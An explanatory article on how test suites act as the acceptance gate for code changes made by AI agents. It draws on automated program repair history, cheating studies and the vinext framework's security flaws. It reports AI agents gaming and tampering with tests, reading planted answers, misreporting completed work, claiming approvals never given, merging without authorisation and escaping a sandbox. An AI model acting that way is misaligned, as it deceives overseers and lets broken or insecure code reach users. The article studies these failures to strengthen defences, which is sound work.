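# Test suites as security boundaries for changes made by AI agents

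## How tests decide which automated changes are accepted

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. A test suite is a set of small programs that do this automatically. Developers have long run one on every proposed change, mostly to make sure that new work does not break old work. Now that AI agents (systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human direction) also make changes, the test suite often decides whether a change is accepted. A check that can block a change is called a gate.

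The reason is volume. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Human reading has not sped up to match. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review what those same agents wrote. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure deserves a little suspicion.)

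The pattern is similar in public code, where developers usually propose a change as a pull request, a bundle of edits that waits for acceptance into the main copy of the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people, about 71% of the agents' pull requests got some review. In 58% of those cases the only reviewers were other agents, so roughly 70% of all the agents' pull requests had no human review on record. Both figures probably overstate how often human review is missing, since a maintainer can read a change carefully and leave no comment. Agents were also the only reviewers on 53% of the reviewed pull requests that people wrote.

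Human approval may not add much to what the tests catch. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory of review from what practitioners write online. It proposes that reviewers start skimming when they have more to read, and that AI-written code looks tidy enough to pass a skim. As one practitioner put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". The paper has not tested these hypotheses, but if they are right, the tests are the only serious check on many changes that a person has approved.

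### One change, from edit to merge

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug in a shop's billing code. The agent reads the code, edits a separate copy (a branch), and runs the tests, revising its changes until every test passes. It then opens a pull request. A server builds the changed program and runs the tests itself, so acceptance does not depend on the agent's report.

A project's settings determine when a change can be merged. GitHub's documentation page *About protected branches* describes the usual settings. A project can require particular status checks, typically including the test run, and GitHub then blocks the merge until every required check has the status "successful", "skipped" or "neutral". Because GitHub relies on the reported status, a check that never ran can still satisfy the requirement. Approval by a human reviewer is a separate, optional requirement. GitHub can also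 merge a pull request automatically once it meets all the requirements. If a project turns on automatic merging and doesn't require review, a change can enter the main codebase without anyone having to look at it after the agent's last edit.

Two changes can each pass the tests alone but break the program when combined, so busy projects often add a merge queue. The queue reruns the required checks on each change together with the latest version of the main branch and any changes ahead of it in the queue.

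### What a test observes

A test supplies an input, runs the code and compares the result with an expected one. The test oracle is whatever decides if the code passes or fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines an oracle's strength as the range of plausible wrong behaviour it can reject, which is a more useful definition than the number of tests.

A little notation makes the limits plain. Let f be the program, s the behaviour its owners require, and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) the tests, each an input with its expected result. Then:

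- f passes if f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every test i;
- f is correct if f(x) = s(x) for every valid input x.

If the expected results are right, so that yᵢ = s(xᵢ), every correct program passes. An incorrect program can also pass if the tests omit even one valid input, and for nearly all real software they cover only a tiny fraction of the valid inputs. A wrong pass is a change that passes the tests without doing what its owners asked. Wrong passes are possible because of coverage gaps, meaning required behaviour that no test checks.

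The notation makes real tests look more thorough than they are, because it treats a program as something that only returns values. Programs also write files, send messages and take time, and a test that compares only returned values does not check these effects. Jarmak adds that the behaviour of a whole codebase depends on configuration, the versions of other people's libraries, stored data and the timing of simultaneous operations. Tests run under only one or a few sets of these conditions. Comparing results also gives no direct evidence of how the program produced them. A program that works out the answers and one that only stores the answers for the tested inputs return the same results on those inputs.

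### Four places where a suite is the gate

In the merging case above, a wrong pass exposes users to one defective change, which somebody may later notice and remove.

An incorrect solution that passes the tests can do more damage in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, giving each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. The trainer does not have to show the model a correct answer. For programming tasks, the test suite can produce the reward, say 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. An incorrect solution that passes then gets the same reward as a correct one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat that behaviour on later tasks. Reward hacking is the general name for scoring well on a measure while failing its purpose.

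Benchmarks use tests to compare systems. SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source project and the code as it stood before the fix, then runs tests on the agent's version. The published score is the share of problems solved. These tests can err in both directions, so that yᵢ ≠ s(xᵢ) in the notation above. Jarmak recounts that 93 professional developers screened the 500 tasks of a subset called SWE-bench Verified, but that OpenAI later audited 138 of them and found flawed tests in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the subset even if the other 362 were all sound. Some of the flawed tests accepted fixes that did not meet the report's requirements, while others rejected valid fixes because they required an implementation detail that was not in the report.

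The last use of tests is to decide which changes an automated search keeps. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents inside several such search loops, and they write that oversight "collapses" onto the test suite. One loop, Autoresearch, has the agent refine a program step by step and always keeps the version with the best test score so far. Another, AIDE, grows a tree of versions and picks the most promising one to extend. A loop of this kind becomes a self-improvement loop when it edits the agent's own code or the code that trains its successor. If the tests wrongly pass a change in such a loop, every later edit can build on it, and there may be no natural point for anyone to go back and check it.

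### Coverage, and a fee that passes

The commonest measure of a suite is coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Two versions are in wide use:

- line coverage = executable lines that at least one test runs ÷ all executable lines
- branch coverage = branch outcomes that at least one test takes ÷ all branch outcomes

A branch is a point where the program goes one way or another depending on a condition, so a single "if" has two outcomes. Branch coverage is usually stricter than line coverage, because a program can run every line without ever reaching a case where a condition is false and the code skips a step.

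Suppose a function charges a 2% fee on amounts above 100 and nothing otherwise. Its two tests check that the fee is 0 for an amount of 50 and 4 for an amount of 200. The tests cover both outcomes of the function's only condition, so branch coverage is 2 ÷ 2, or 100%. Line coverage is also 100%.

One version might return 4 for every amount above 100, and another might charge the right percentage but start at 60 instead of 100.

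| Amount | Required fee | Always 4 above 100 | 2% above 60 | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | no |
| 150 | 3 | 4 | 3 | no |
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 20 | no |

Both wrong versions pass the tests with 100% coverage. The flat fee overcharges a customer who moves 150 and undercharges one who moves 1,000 by 16. A third test, at 1,000, would catch the flat fee but not the misplaced threshold. A test at exactly 100 would catch the misplaced threshold, but a version whose fee begins at 120 would still pass.

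Coverage measures only whether tests run the code, not whether they check its results. If both comparisons were deleted from this suite, it would still run the function on 50 and 200, and coverage would remain 100%. Low coverage is still informative because it reveals code that the tests never run and so cannot check, but high coverage doesn't show whether any comparison would fail if a line were wrong. Mutation testing examines this by deliberately introducing small errors.

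A human programmer who had read the requirement would probably multiply by 0.02 rather than write the flat fee, so the two-test suite may serve a human team well enough for years. It gives much less protection against a process that searches for any code that passes the tests. Software engineers had such processes well before they had language models.

### Program repair before language models

Automated program repair tries to fix bugs without a programmer. Its best-known early tools used generate-and-validate, a method that produces many candidate patches (small edits to the program), runs the tests on each, and accepts one that passes them all. Smith, Barr and colleagues describe the most prominent of these tools, GenProg, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* GenProg started from a program with at least one failing test. It used the failing runs to estimate which statements were at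 fault, then deleted statements or copied in others from elsewhere in the same program. Each candidate's fitness score was a weighted count of the tests it passed, and fitter candidates were more likely to supply material for the next round. The process stopped when a candidate passed every test or time ran out.

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches. They called a patch plausible if it produced correct outputs for all the inputs in the test suite, and correct if it actually removed the defect. Of GenProg's 414 reported patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct, and those 5 covered 2 of the 105 defects.

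GenProg accepts only patches that pass its tests, but most of the patches were not even plausible because the checking was faulty. For one image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. They did not check the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the test script ran on the same copy of PHP that GenProg had just modified, so a patch could affect the script used to test it.

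Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues explain that when a test triggers a bug in a feature no other test uses, removing the feature makes the failure go away. Several of the bugs were in safety checks that fired when they should not have. The suite had a test for the false alarm but none for a case where the check should fire, so the tool removed the check. In one case this reopened an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run their own code. The researchers also built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

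Better tests did not help GenProg find more correct patches. When Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts and added tests that exposed each wrong patch, the tool produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After two more tests, it produced none, probably because most of the correct fixes could not be built by deleting and copying statements. Current agents are not so limited, so 5 in 414 does not indicate how often they go wrong. But the acceptance rule is the same, and a more capable search finds more ways to satisfy it, including wrong ones.

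Before 2015, researchers in automated program repair seldom checked whether their patches were correct. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) credits Smith and colleagues with changing that. Their experiment used 778 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a beginners' course in C. Repair tools, including GenProg, tried to repair each version and accepted a patch only if it passed all the tests the instructor had written. The researchers then ran the accepted patches on a second suite that the tools had never used. The median GenProg patch passed 75% of the tests in that second suite.

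Smith and colleagues said the patches overfit, a machine learning term meaning that they fitted the particular tests and not the requirement behind them. Giving the tools only a quarter or half of the instructor's tests made the patches worse. Programs that passed more of the instructor's tests before repair also passed more of the reserve suite afterward, but the repairs themselves added little to that result. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was about as likely to break behavior checked by the reserve suite as to fix it. The instructor's versions of the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages may not apply to large software.

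The students had been fixing the same programs, using an automatic grader that showed how many tests they passed but never the tests themselves. Their fixes also overfit, and the tools did no worse.

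## Why the test suite counts as part of the defences

GenProg had no wish to deceive anyone, and the students were presumably trying to fix their programs. Both still overfitted the tests. So the case for treating a suite as a defence doesn't depend on dishonest agents. It runs like this:

1. The suite alone decides which changes go in.
2. The suite has coverage gaps, so some wrong changes would pass it.
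3. The author of a change is optimising to pass: it revises the change in response to the test results and stops when every test passes.
4. Therefore the author finds gaps by search, and not only by chance.

Step 4 changes how one should judge a test suite. With ordinary bugs, a gap in the tests matters in proportion to how often programmers make mistakes there, so a team can sensibly leave an obscure feature untested. But a search continues after each failed attempt, so a single reachable gap may be enough to let a bad change through.

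Some of these premises are better supported than others. The first is false when someone reads each change carefully, but true almost by definition in reinforcement learning and automated search, where nobody looks at individual attempts. The second holds for nearly all real software. The third was plainly true of GenProg, but whether it holds for current agents is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the agent, the task and what information the agent has about the gate.

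When a team stops reading changes and its test suite becomes the only check, the suite is serving as a defence, even if nobody intended it to. Many suites grew one test at a time, often after a bug, to stop the same bug coming back. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks "must be secure by design" because frontier models hack rewards spontaneously. The argument applies somewhat less strongly to merging, because developers also run a project's suite all day, and tests strict enough to stop every clever wrong change would be slow and would probably reject some good ones. A team can reasonably keep its suite as a quality tool if people still read every change.

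### What repeated attempts do to a small error rate

Suppose a wrong patch has probability p = 0.02 of passing the tests. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n wrong patches passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Attempts | Each slips through 2% of the time | Each slips through 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
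| 35 | 51% | 7% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 86% |

Making the suite ten times stricter lets it withstand about ten times as many attempts. That helps a lot if each attempt takes a person an hour, but much less if an agent can make a thousand overnight.

The formula gives the chance that some attempt passes wrongly, but a loop usually stops at its first pass, which may be correct. If each attempt is correct with probability c and wrongly passes with probability w, and correct changes always pass, then the first change to pass is wrong with probability w ÷ (w + c). With w still at 2%, about 4% of accepted changes are wrong if the agent solves the task on half its attempts. That share rises to half if the agent solves the task on 2% of attempts, and to about 91% if it solves it on 0.2%. Only the difficulty of the task differs between these cases, so a good record on easy work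 is weak evidence of how the same suite will do on hard work.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. An average of 2% might mean 2% on every task, or it might mean that the agent always finds a gap on 2 tasks in 100 and never finds one on the other 98. In the second case, 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task still have only a 2% chance of finding a gap. For a given average, any variation between tasks lowers the true chance below the formula's figure. An agent that repeats the same mistake on every attempt has the same effect.

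Feedback from failed tests can make an agent more likely to get a bad change through on later attempts. If its chance of success starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, it has a 49% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 2%. How fast the chance rises depends on how much the test results reveal. For example, a program might guess its way through a suite that checks ten yes-or-no answers. If the suite reports only an overall pass or fail, there are 1,024 possible combinations to try. If it reports on each answer separately, the program can correct its wrong guesses and pass on the second attempt. Coding agents generally get at least that much information, and often the expected value as well.

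### Four parties, and what tests can do about each

"Wrong change" covers several situations that call for different tests.

Test suites are best at catching an agent's honest mistakes. These mistakes tend to involve cases programmers know about, such as boundary values and empty inputs, so a suite that tests those cases will catch many of them. But even an honest agent revises its code until the tests pass, so any remaining errors are ones the tests can't detect, and nothing prompts the agent to keep looking.

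An agent that takes shortcuts will use an exploit, meaning a way to pass the checks without doing the task, when that is easier than doing the work. It may store the expected answers, weaken a test, or copy a solution that somebody left within reach. It does this to save effort, not to do harm, so the tests deter it to the extent that doing the work is the easiest way to pass. Tests that the agent has never seen and checks that it can't edit make exploits harder. On very hard tasks, almost any exploit may still be easier than the work.

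Sometimes an attacker directs the agent, for example by planting instructions in a problem report or web page that the agent reads. The attacker wants only one harmful behaviour in the merged code, so the change can do the requested task properly and pass every test legitimately, while the harm occurs only on an input that no test tries. If the tests are public, the attacker can read them before choosing that input. A suite can enforce a specific prohibition, for example by checking that the program refuses a request without a valid login, but it can't check for additions that nobody thought to forbid.

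Finally, an outsider who never submits a change may attack the code after the project has accepted it. They can exploit a flaw whether it came from malice, a shortcut or an honest mistake. GenProg reopened a security hole by deleting a check, with no attacker involved, and vinext, a web framework, had security flaws even though its test suite passed. To protect against outsiders, a suite needs to test what the program must refuse to do, but developers tend to write such tests less often than tests of what it must do.

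Tests can do little about an attacker's hidden addition, so the real boundary against that attacker is largely the sandbox (the sealed environment where the agent works), the agent's permissions, and review.

A sandbox limits what the agent can do while it works, and permissions limit what it can edit, but neither checks whether the billing code charges the right fee. Once the project merges the change, the code runs outside the sandbox with whatever access the production system has.

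Sandboxes can fail too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reviewers can judge what code does, but most pull requests from agents have no human review on record. Another AI agent can review the code instead. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that AI code review let fewer hacks through, but that separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions. The test suite is therefore one layer among several, but it is the one that runs the code and checks the results, and no other layer does that when nobody reviews the change.

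### Do agents look for shortcuts when nobody asks?

Much of the research on exploits can't show whether agents would exploit tests unprompted, because the researchers asked for the exploits. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), for example, ran over 40,000 trials with a prompt that told agents to hack the task. Such trials show only how weak the tests are. Evidence on the third premise comes from studies that give agents an opportunity to exploit the tests without mentioning it, and from records of ordinary use.

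*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gave agents an opportunity to cheat. It took 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of realistic command-line work, and added a directory containing each task's reference solution and grading tests. Background software logged any access to those files, so the count didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the agent's motives. Five agents attempted every task under five versions of the instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the files, for four of those versions.

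| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to access solution or test files | Told not to read that directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The "no warning" column probably overstates cheating. A notice in the directory explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them, and an agent exploring its workspace will come across them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The general warning is the better guide. Roth and colleagues also consider it the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew the exact weakness would remove it. Under that warning,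 four of the five models still opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than with no warning. Naming the forbidden files worked much better, though not perfectly. One GLM-5.2 agent, told not to read the directory's contents, reasoned that running the files might not count as reading them.

The logging records only the two planted shortcuts, so an agent that cheated some other way counts as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore treat their cheating rates as a lower bound.

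In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model tested searched for the official fix, even though it was nowhere on the machine. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, three runs each, in a sandbox with no network access, and had removed every later version of the code from the project's history. The searches fell into three grades of severity: looking for later versions with the ordinary version-control tools, searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted material, and searching the rest of the disk or testing the sandbox's limits. In one run, the model reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole project and rewind it, so the fix might still be there. It searched one place after another, found nothing, and went back to the task.

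Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged action came on a build-system task, and Gui accepts that inspecting installed packages was part of the job. Two tasks drew no attempts from any model. Both were trivial, and one involved a malformed email address in a copyright notice. Attempts were more common on tasks where results varied most between runs, and Gui treats that variation as a sign of difficulty.

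Some of what Gui counts as cheating is debatable. An engineer asked to fix an old version of Linux might well check whether somebody had already fixed it, so Gui gives that kind of search the lowest severity. A copied official fix would also be correct code, so accepting it at a merge gate would be harmless, but copying would do serious damage in training, where the model would be rewarded for finding answers. Gui attributes the habit to training environments that leaked their answers, which is plausible, but the study looked only at behaviour, not at training. It also left out OpenAI's models for technical reasons.

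The two studies differ on timing. Gui found that models usually start honestly and search once they are stuck, while Roth and colleagues found that, under the general warning, half of the first file accesses came in the first quarter of the run. The difference may only reflect how easy the planted files were to find. In both studies, shortcuts were more common on harder tasks. This is a problem for a gate, because correct solutions to those tasks are scarce and a given rate of wrong passes does the most damage there.

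Rates elsewhere range so widely that no single figure for "how often agents cheat" means much:

- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%.
- On hacking exercises, Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models. Under the baseline prompt 41.5% of runs passed but only 26.1% passed without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes were not genuine. Instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.
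- The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on similar exercises and found that all five cheated, as Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports. Most did not admit it when asked.

The results, including the ranking of models, change with the test. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where the only way to pass is to break the specification, all four did so on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, none exceeded 2%. GLM-5.2 was the worst of the four on the planted files but the best on ImpossibleBench.

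### What agents do in ordinary use

Agents face temptations more often in benchmarks than in daily work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from the staff of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. A language model used a detailed rubric to judge each session for overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a check or a review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

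In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. Agents merged changes into the main codebase without authorisation, claimed approvals that reviewing agents never gave, and disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported the conversion as complete. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. It is unclear why the two groups differ so much. They had different users and work, and Zhang warns against comparing models across the data for much the same reason.

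These percentages count sessions with a severe case of misconduct, which can occur without any wrong change passing the tests, so they are not comparable to the similar 2% figure in the search arithmetic. They show that some agents interfere with the gate itself, even in work that nobody set up as a trap. About 95 of the 4,990 SWE-chat sessions judged for monitor evasion had a severe case. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints from users and lists 45 reports of test tampering among 3,607 incidents. Nobody has verified these reports or knows how many sessions passed without incident, so a rate can't be calculated from them.

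Together, the studies support a weaker version of the third premise. Most agents do most tasks without looking for a way around them, but agents do look for one in a minority of runs, and harder tasks make this more likely.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Knowing that the tests decide whether a change is accepted may itself encourage agents to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments using programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of those in teams in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work.

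Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. This is close to a direct test of the argument's first and third premises together, and it suggests that agents are more inclined to aim at passing the suite when they know it alone decides whether their code is accepted, which would link the two premises.

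Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Later intervention helped only partly. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

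Attempts by different agents are not independent. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating did not always continue on new work, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

These rates come from an extreme setting. No honest solution could pass, so every accepted change was wrong, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Most of the agents also ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

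Hu and colleagues studied how hacking spreads between agents on problems that agents could solve. They deliberately trained small models to hack, first on documents about the weaknesses of a test program and then by rewarding them for passing it, so the hacking in those models is not evidence that agents hack spontaneously. The agents that received their code, however, were ordinary models that nobody had told to copy the hack. After seeing ten passing submissions from one of the hacking agents, Claude Opus 4.7 used the hack in 84.9% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

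They also analysed when hacks multiply. In a simplified version, let x be the share of hacks among passing submissions, k the number of earlier submissions each agent sees, θ the chance that an agent adopts a hack after seeing exactly one, and u the chance that it solves the task properly after seeing none. While x is small, an agent sees a hack with probability about kx, so the share in the next round is about kθx ÷ u. Hacks spread if kθ is greater than u and die out if it is smaller. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, they die out on a task that agents solve 80% of the time and grow by a factor of 2.5 each round on one solved 20% of the time. The experiments fit this pattern. Correct submissions generally diluted the hacks across all tasks, but on hard tasks the hacks persisted in several chains of agents after the original source had gone.

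### Whether better-behaved models will remove the problem

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat, according to Cawley's TechRadar article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the AI security firm Gray Swan publishes the results of its safety tests on new models. Its reward-hacking benchmark puts agents through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal adds results of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

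The scenarios go beyond test suites. In one, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins of error are also wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise, so developers can probably train much of this behaviour away.

At a rate of 0.8%, we should expect about 80 cheating runs in every 10,000 that offer a similar opportunity, whether or not the runs are independent, so there is still a good deal for the tests to catch. Progress also hasn't been steady across every kind of misconduct. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

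A low cheating rate in tests may also fail to carry over to real work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a test environment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the author added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the other environments with planted shortcuts, but it did exploit an ordinary benchmark task whose grader had known flaws. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, some of the improvement that benchmarks record comes from models recognising a benchmark.

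Better model behaviour mainly addresses the problem of agents that take shortcuts. Even a perfectly honest model makes mistakes and stops revising when the tests pass, and outsiders can exploit its errors as easily as anyone else's. A public project doesn't choose which models its contributors use, so its test suite has to be adequate for changes from Gemini 3.8 Flash as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

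## Security flaws behind a passing suite: the vinext case

The web framework vinext shows how an AI agent can write code that passes its tests but unintentionally contains serious flaws that outsiders could exploit. A web framework is ready-made code for common website tasks, such as deciding which page answers a request, checking logins and keeping copies of pages for reuse. Vercel develops Next.js, one of the most popular frameworks, and hosts sites built with it. Cloudflare, which also hosts websites, wanted Next.js sites to run more easily on its servers, so in February 2026 one of its engineering managers had an AI model write vinext as a replacement.

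*How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Faulkner built vinext. He spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, then gave it one feature at a time. The model wrote the code and its tests and ran the suite. The change went in if the tests passed; otherwise, the model got the error output and tried again. The project took under a week, more than 800 sessions and about $1,100 in model fees. Cloudflare had tried to build such a framework once before and given up.

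The suite had over 1,700 unit tests, which check individual parts of the program, and 380 browser tests, which load whole pages and use them as a visitor would. Some tests came directly from the Next.js suite. AI wrote most of the code and tests, according to the project's introduction, which is reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *vinext*. Other agents reviewed the pull requests. Faulkner wrote that "every line passes the same quality gates you'd expect from human-written code". He also corrected the model regularly and says that some of its pull requests were wrong, so the tests were not quite the only check.

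The 94% "coverage" in Cloudflare's announcement is the share of Next.js's programming interface that vinext supports, not the share of vinext's code that the tests run.

### What outsiders found

Within days, Vercel's security staff had examined the new framework. The company's chief executive, posting as @rauchg, announced seven vulnerabilities: two critical, two high, two medium and one low.

The security company Hacktron ran its AI scanner on vinext overnight. Pedhapati and Jaiswal report in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext* that it returned 45 findings. They dropped some minor issues and a few false positives, and confirmed 24 by hand. Four are rated critical and seven high. There are fewer than 24 separate holes, because many of the findings share a cause and a few are only matters of code quality. Some overlap with Vercel's seven. Pedhapati and Jaiswal warn that the scanner often gets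 severity wrong, though they stand by the critical ratings.

A third company, cubic, ran thousands of agents on the code for 24 hours. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) reports that the agents found hundreds of bugs and security issues, including a way past the login check.

All three companies had something to gain. Hacktron and cubic sell this kind of scan, and Vercel could lose hosting customers because vinext makes it easier to leave. PentesterLab (2026), which sells security training, joked about "spite-auditing". These interests may have inflated the counts and severities, and they help explain why a week-old experiment got so much scrutiny. There is little reason to doubt the main flaws, though, because Cloudflare fixed them.

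### Why the tests passed

The worst flaw could give one visitor another visitor's session, the record that tells a site who is logged in. While one request waits for a database, the server starts on the next, so the framework has to keep their data apart. The model had two ways to do this and picked the simpler one, which did not fully isolate requests. On Cloudflare's own hosting platform, even that mechanism was unavailable, so vinext fell back on a single record that all requests shared. If a second request overwrote that record while the first was waiting, the first visitor would get the second visitor's data.

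The tests sent one request at a time, so no other request could overwrite the record. Pedhapati and Jaiswal think the model chose the simpler mechanism because it passed the tests. This is a guess, but nothing in the test results was a reason for it to reconsider.

To catch this kind of flaw, a test has to treat the overlapping requests as a single input, and the number of cases grows quickly. Two requests of five steps each can interleave in 252 orders. A test that sends both at once covers only one of those orders per run, and that order may not mix up the data.

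Another flaw arose because vinext lacked an undocumented caching precaution that Next.js takes. Frameworks save time by caching, which means storing a response and reusing it when the same request comes again. Next.js avoids sharing a cached response when the request carries login details, since the response may be private. Pedhapati and Jaiswal found this precaution in neither the documentation nor the tests, and say it grew out of incidents on live sites. The model worked from the documented behaviour, so vinext treated two people's requests for "my profile" as the same request and served the first person's profile to everyone who asked afterwards.

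Other flaws arose between components that each worked correctly on their own. Web addresses can contain encoded characters, which a server must decode before it can tell which page to serve. Next.js decodes an address once and passes the result to every component, but in vinext several components did their own decoding. The login check could therefore treat an address as unprotected, while the component that ran after it decoded the same address further and served a protected page. Unit tests of either component would pass, because each handled the address it received reasonably. Ordinary browser tests would pass too, because the mismatch appeared only with unusual addresses.

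In Next.js, a login check applies to the whole site unless the developer limits it. By default, vinext skipped the check for API routes, the addresses that return data to other programs. A developer who moved a site from Next.js to vinext and tested its pages would see the login screen as expected, but anyone could fetch the data behind those pages.

### Tests chosen feature by feature

The flaw that cubic found was different because Next.js already had a relevant test. Version 16 of Next.js lets developers define a login check under a new name. vinext recognised that name during development but ignored it in the finished version of a site, so the check did not run once the site went live.

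Sanglé-Ferrière attributes the miss to how Cloudflare selected tests. On his account, the developers listed vinext's features and copied the matching Next.js tests. This method quickly covers a broad range of normal use, but it tends to omit the unusual tests that a mature project adds after something goes wrong. One group of Next.js tests checks what happens when a file that should define a login check does not define one properly. Cloudflare never copied this group because other tests already "covered" the feature.

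He adds that the model could not have known about the new name, which was introduced after most models' training data ends. This seems too strong, because Faulkner saw the model read the internal code of Next.js while debugging. It could have looked the name up, though nothing in the test results prompted it to.

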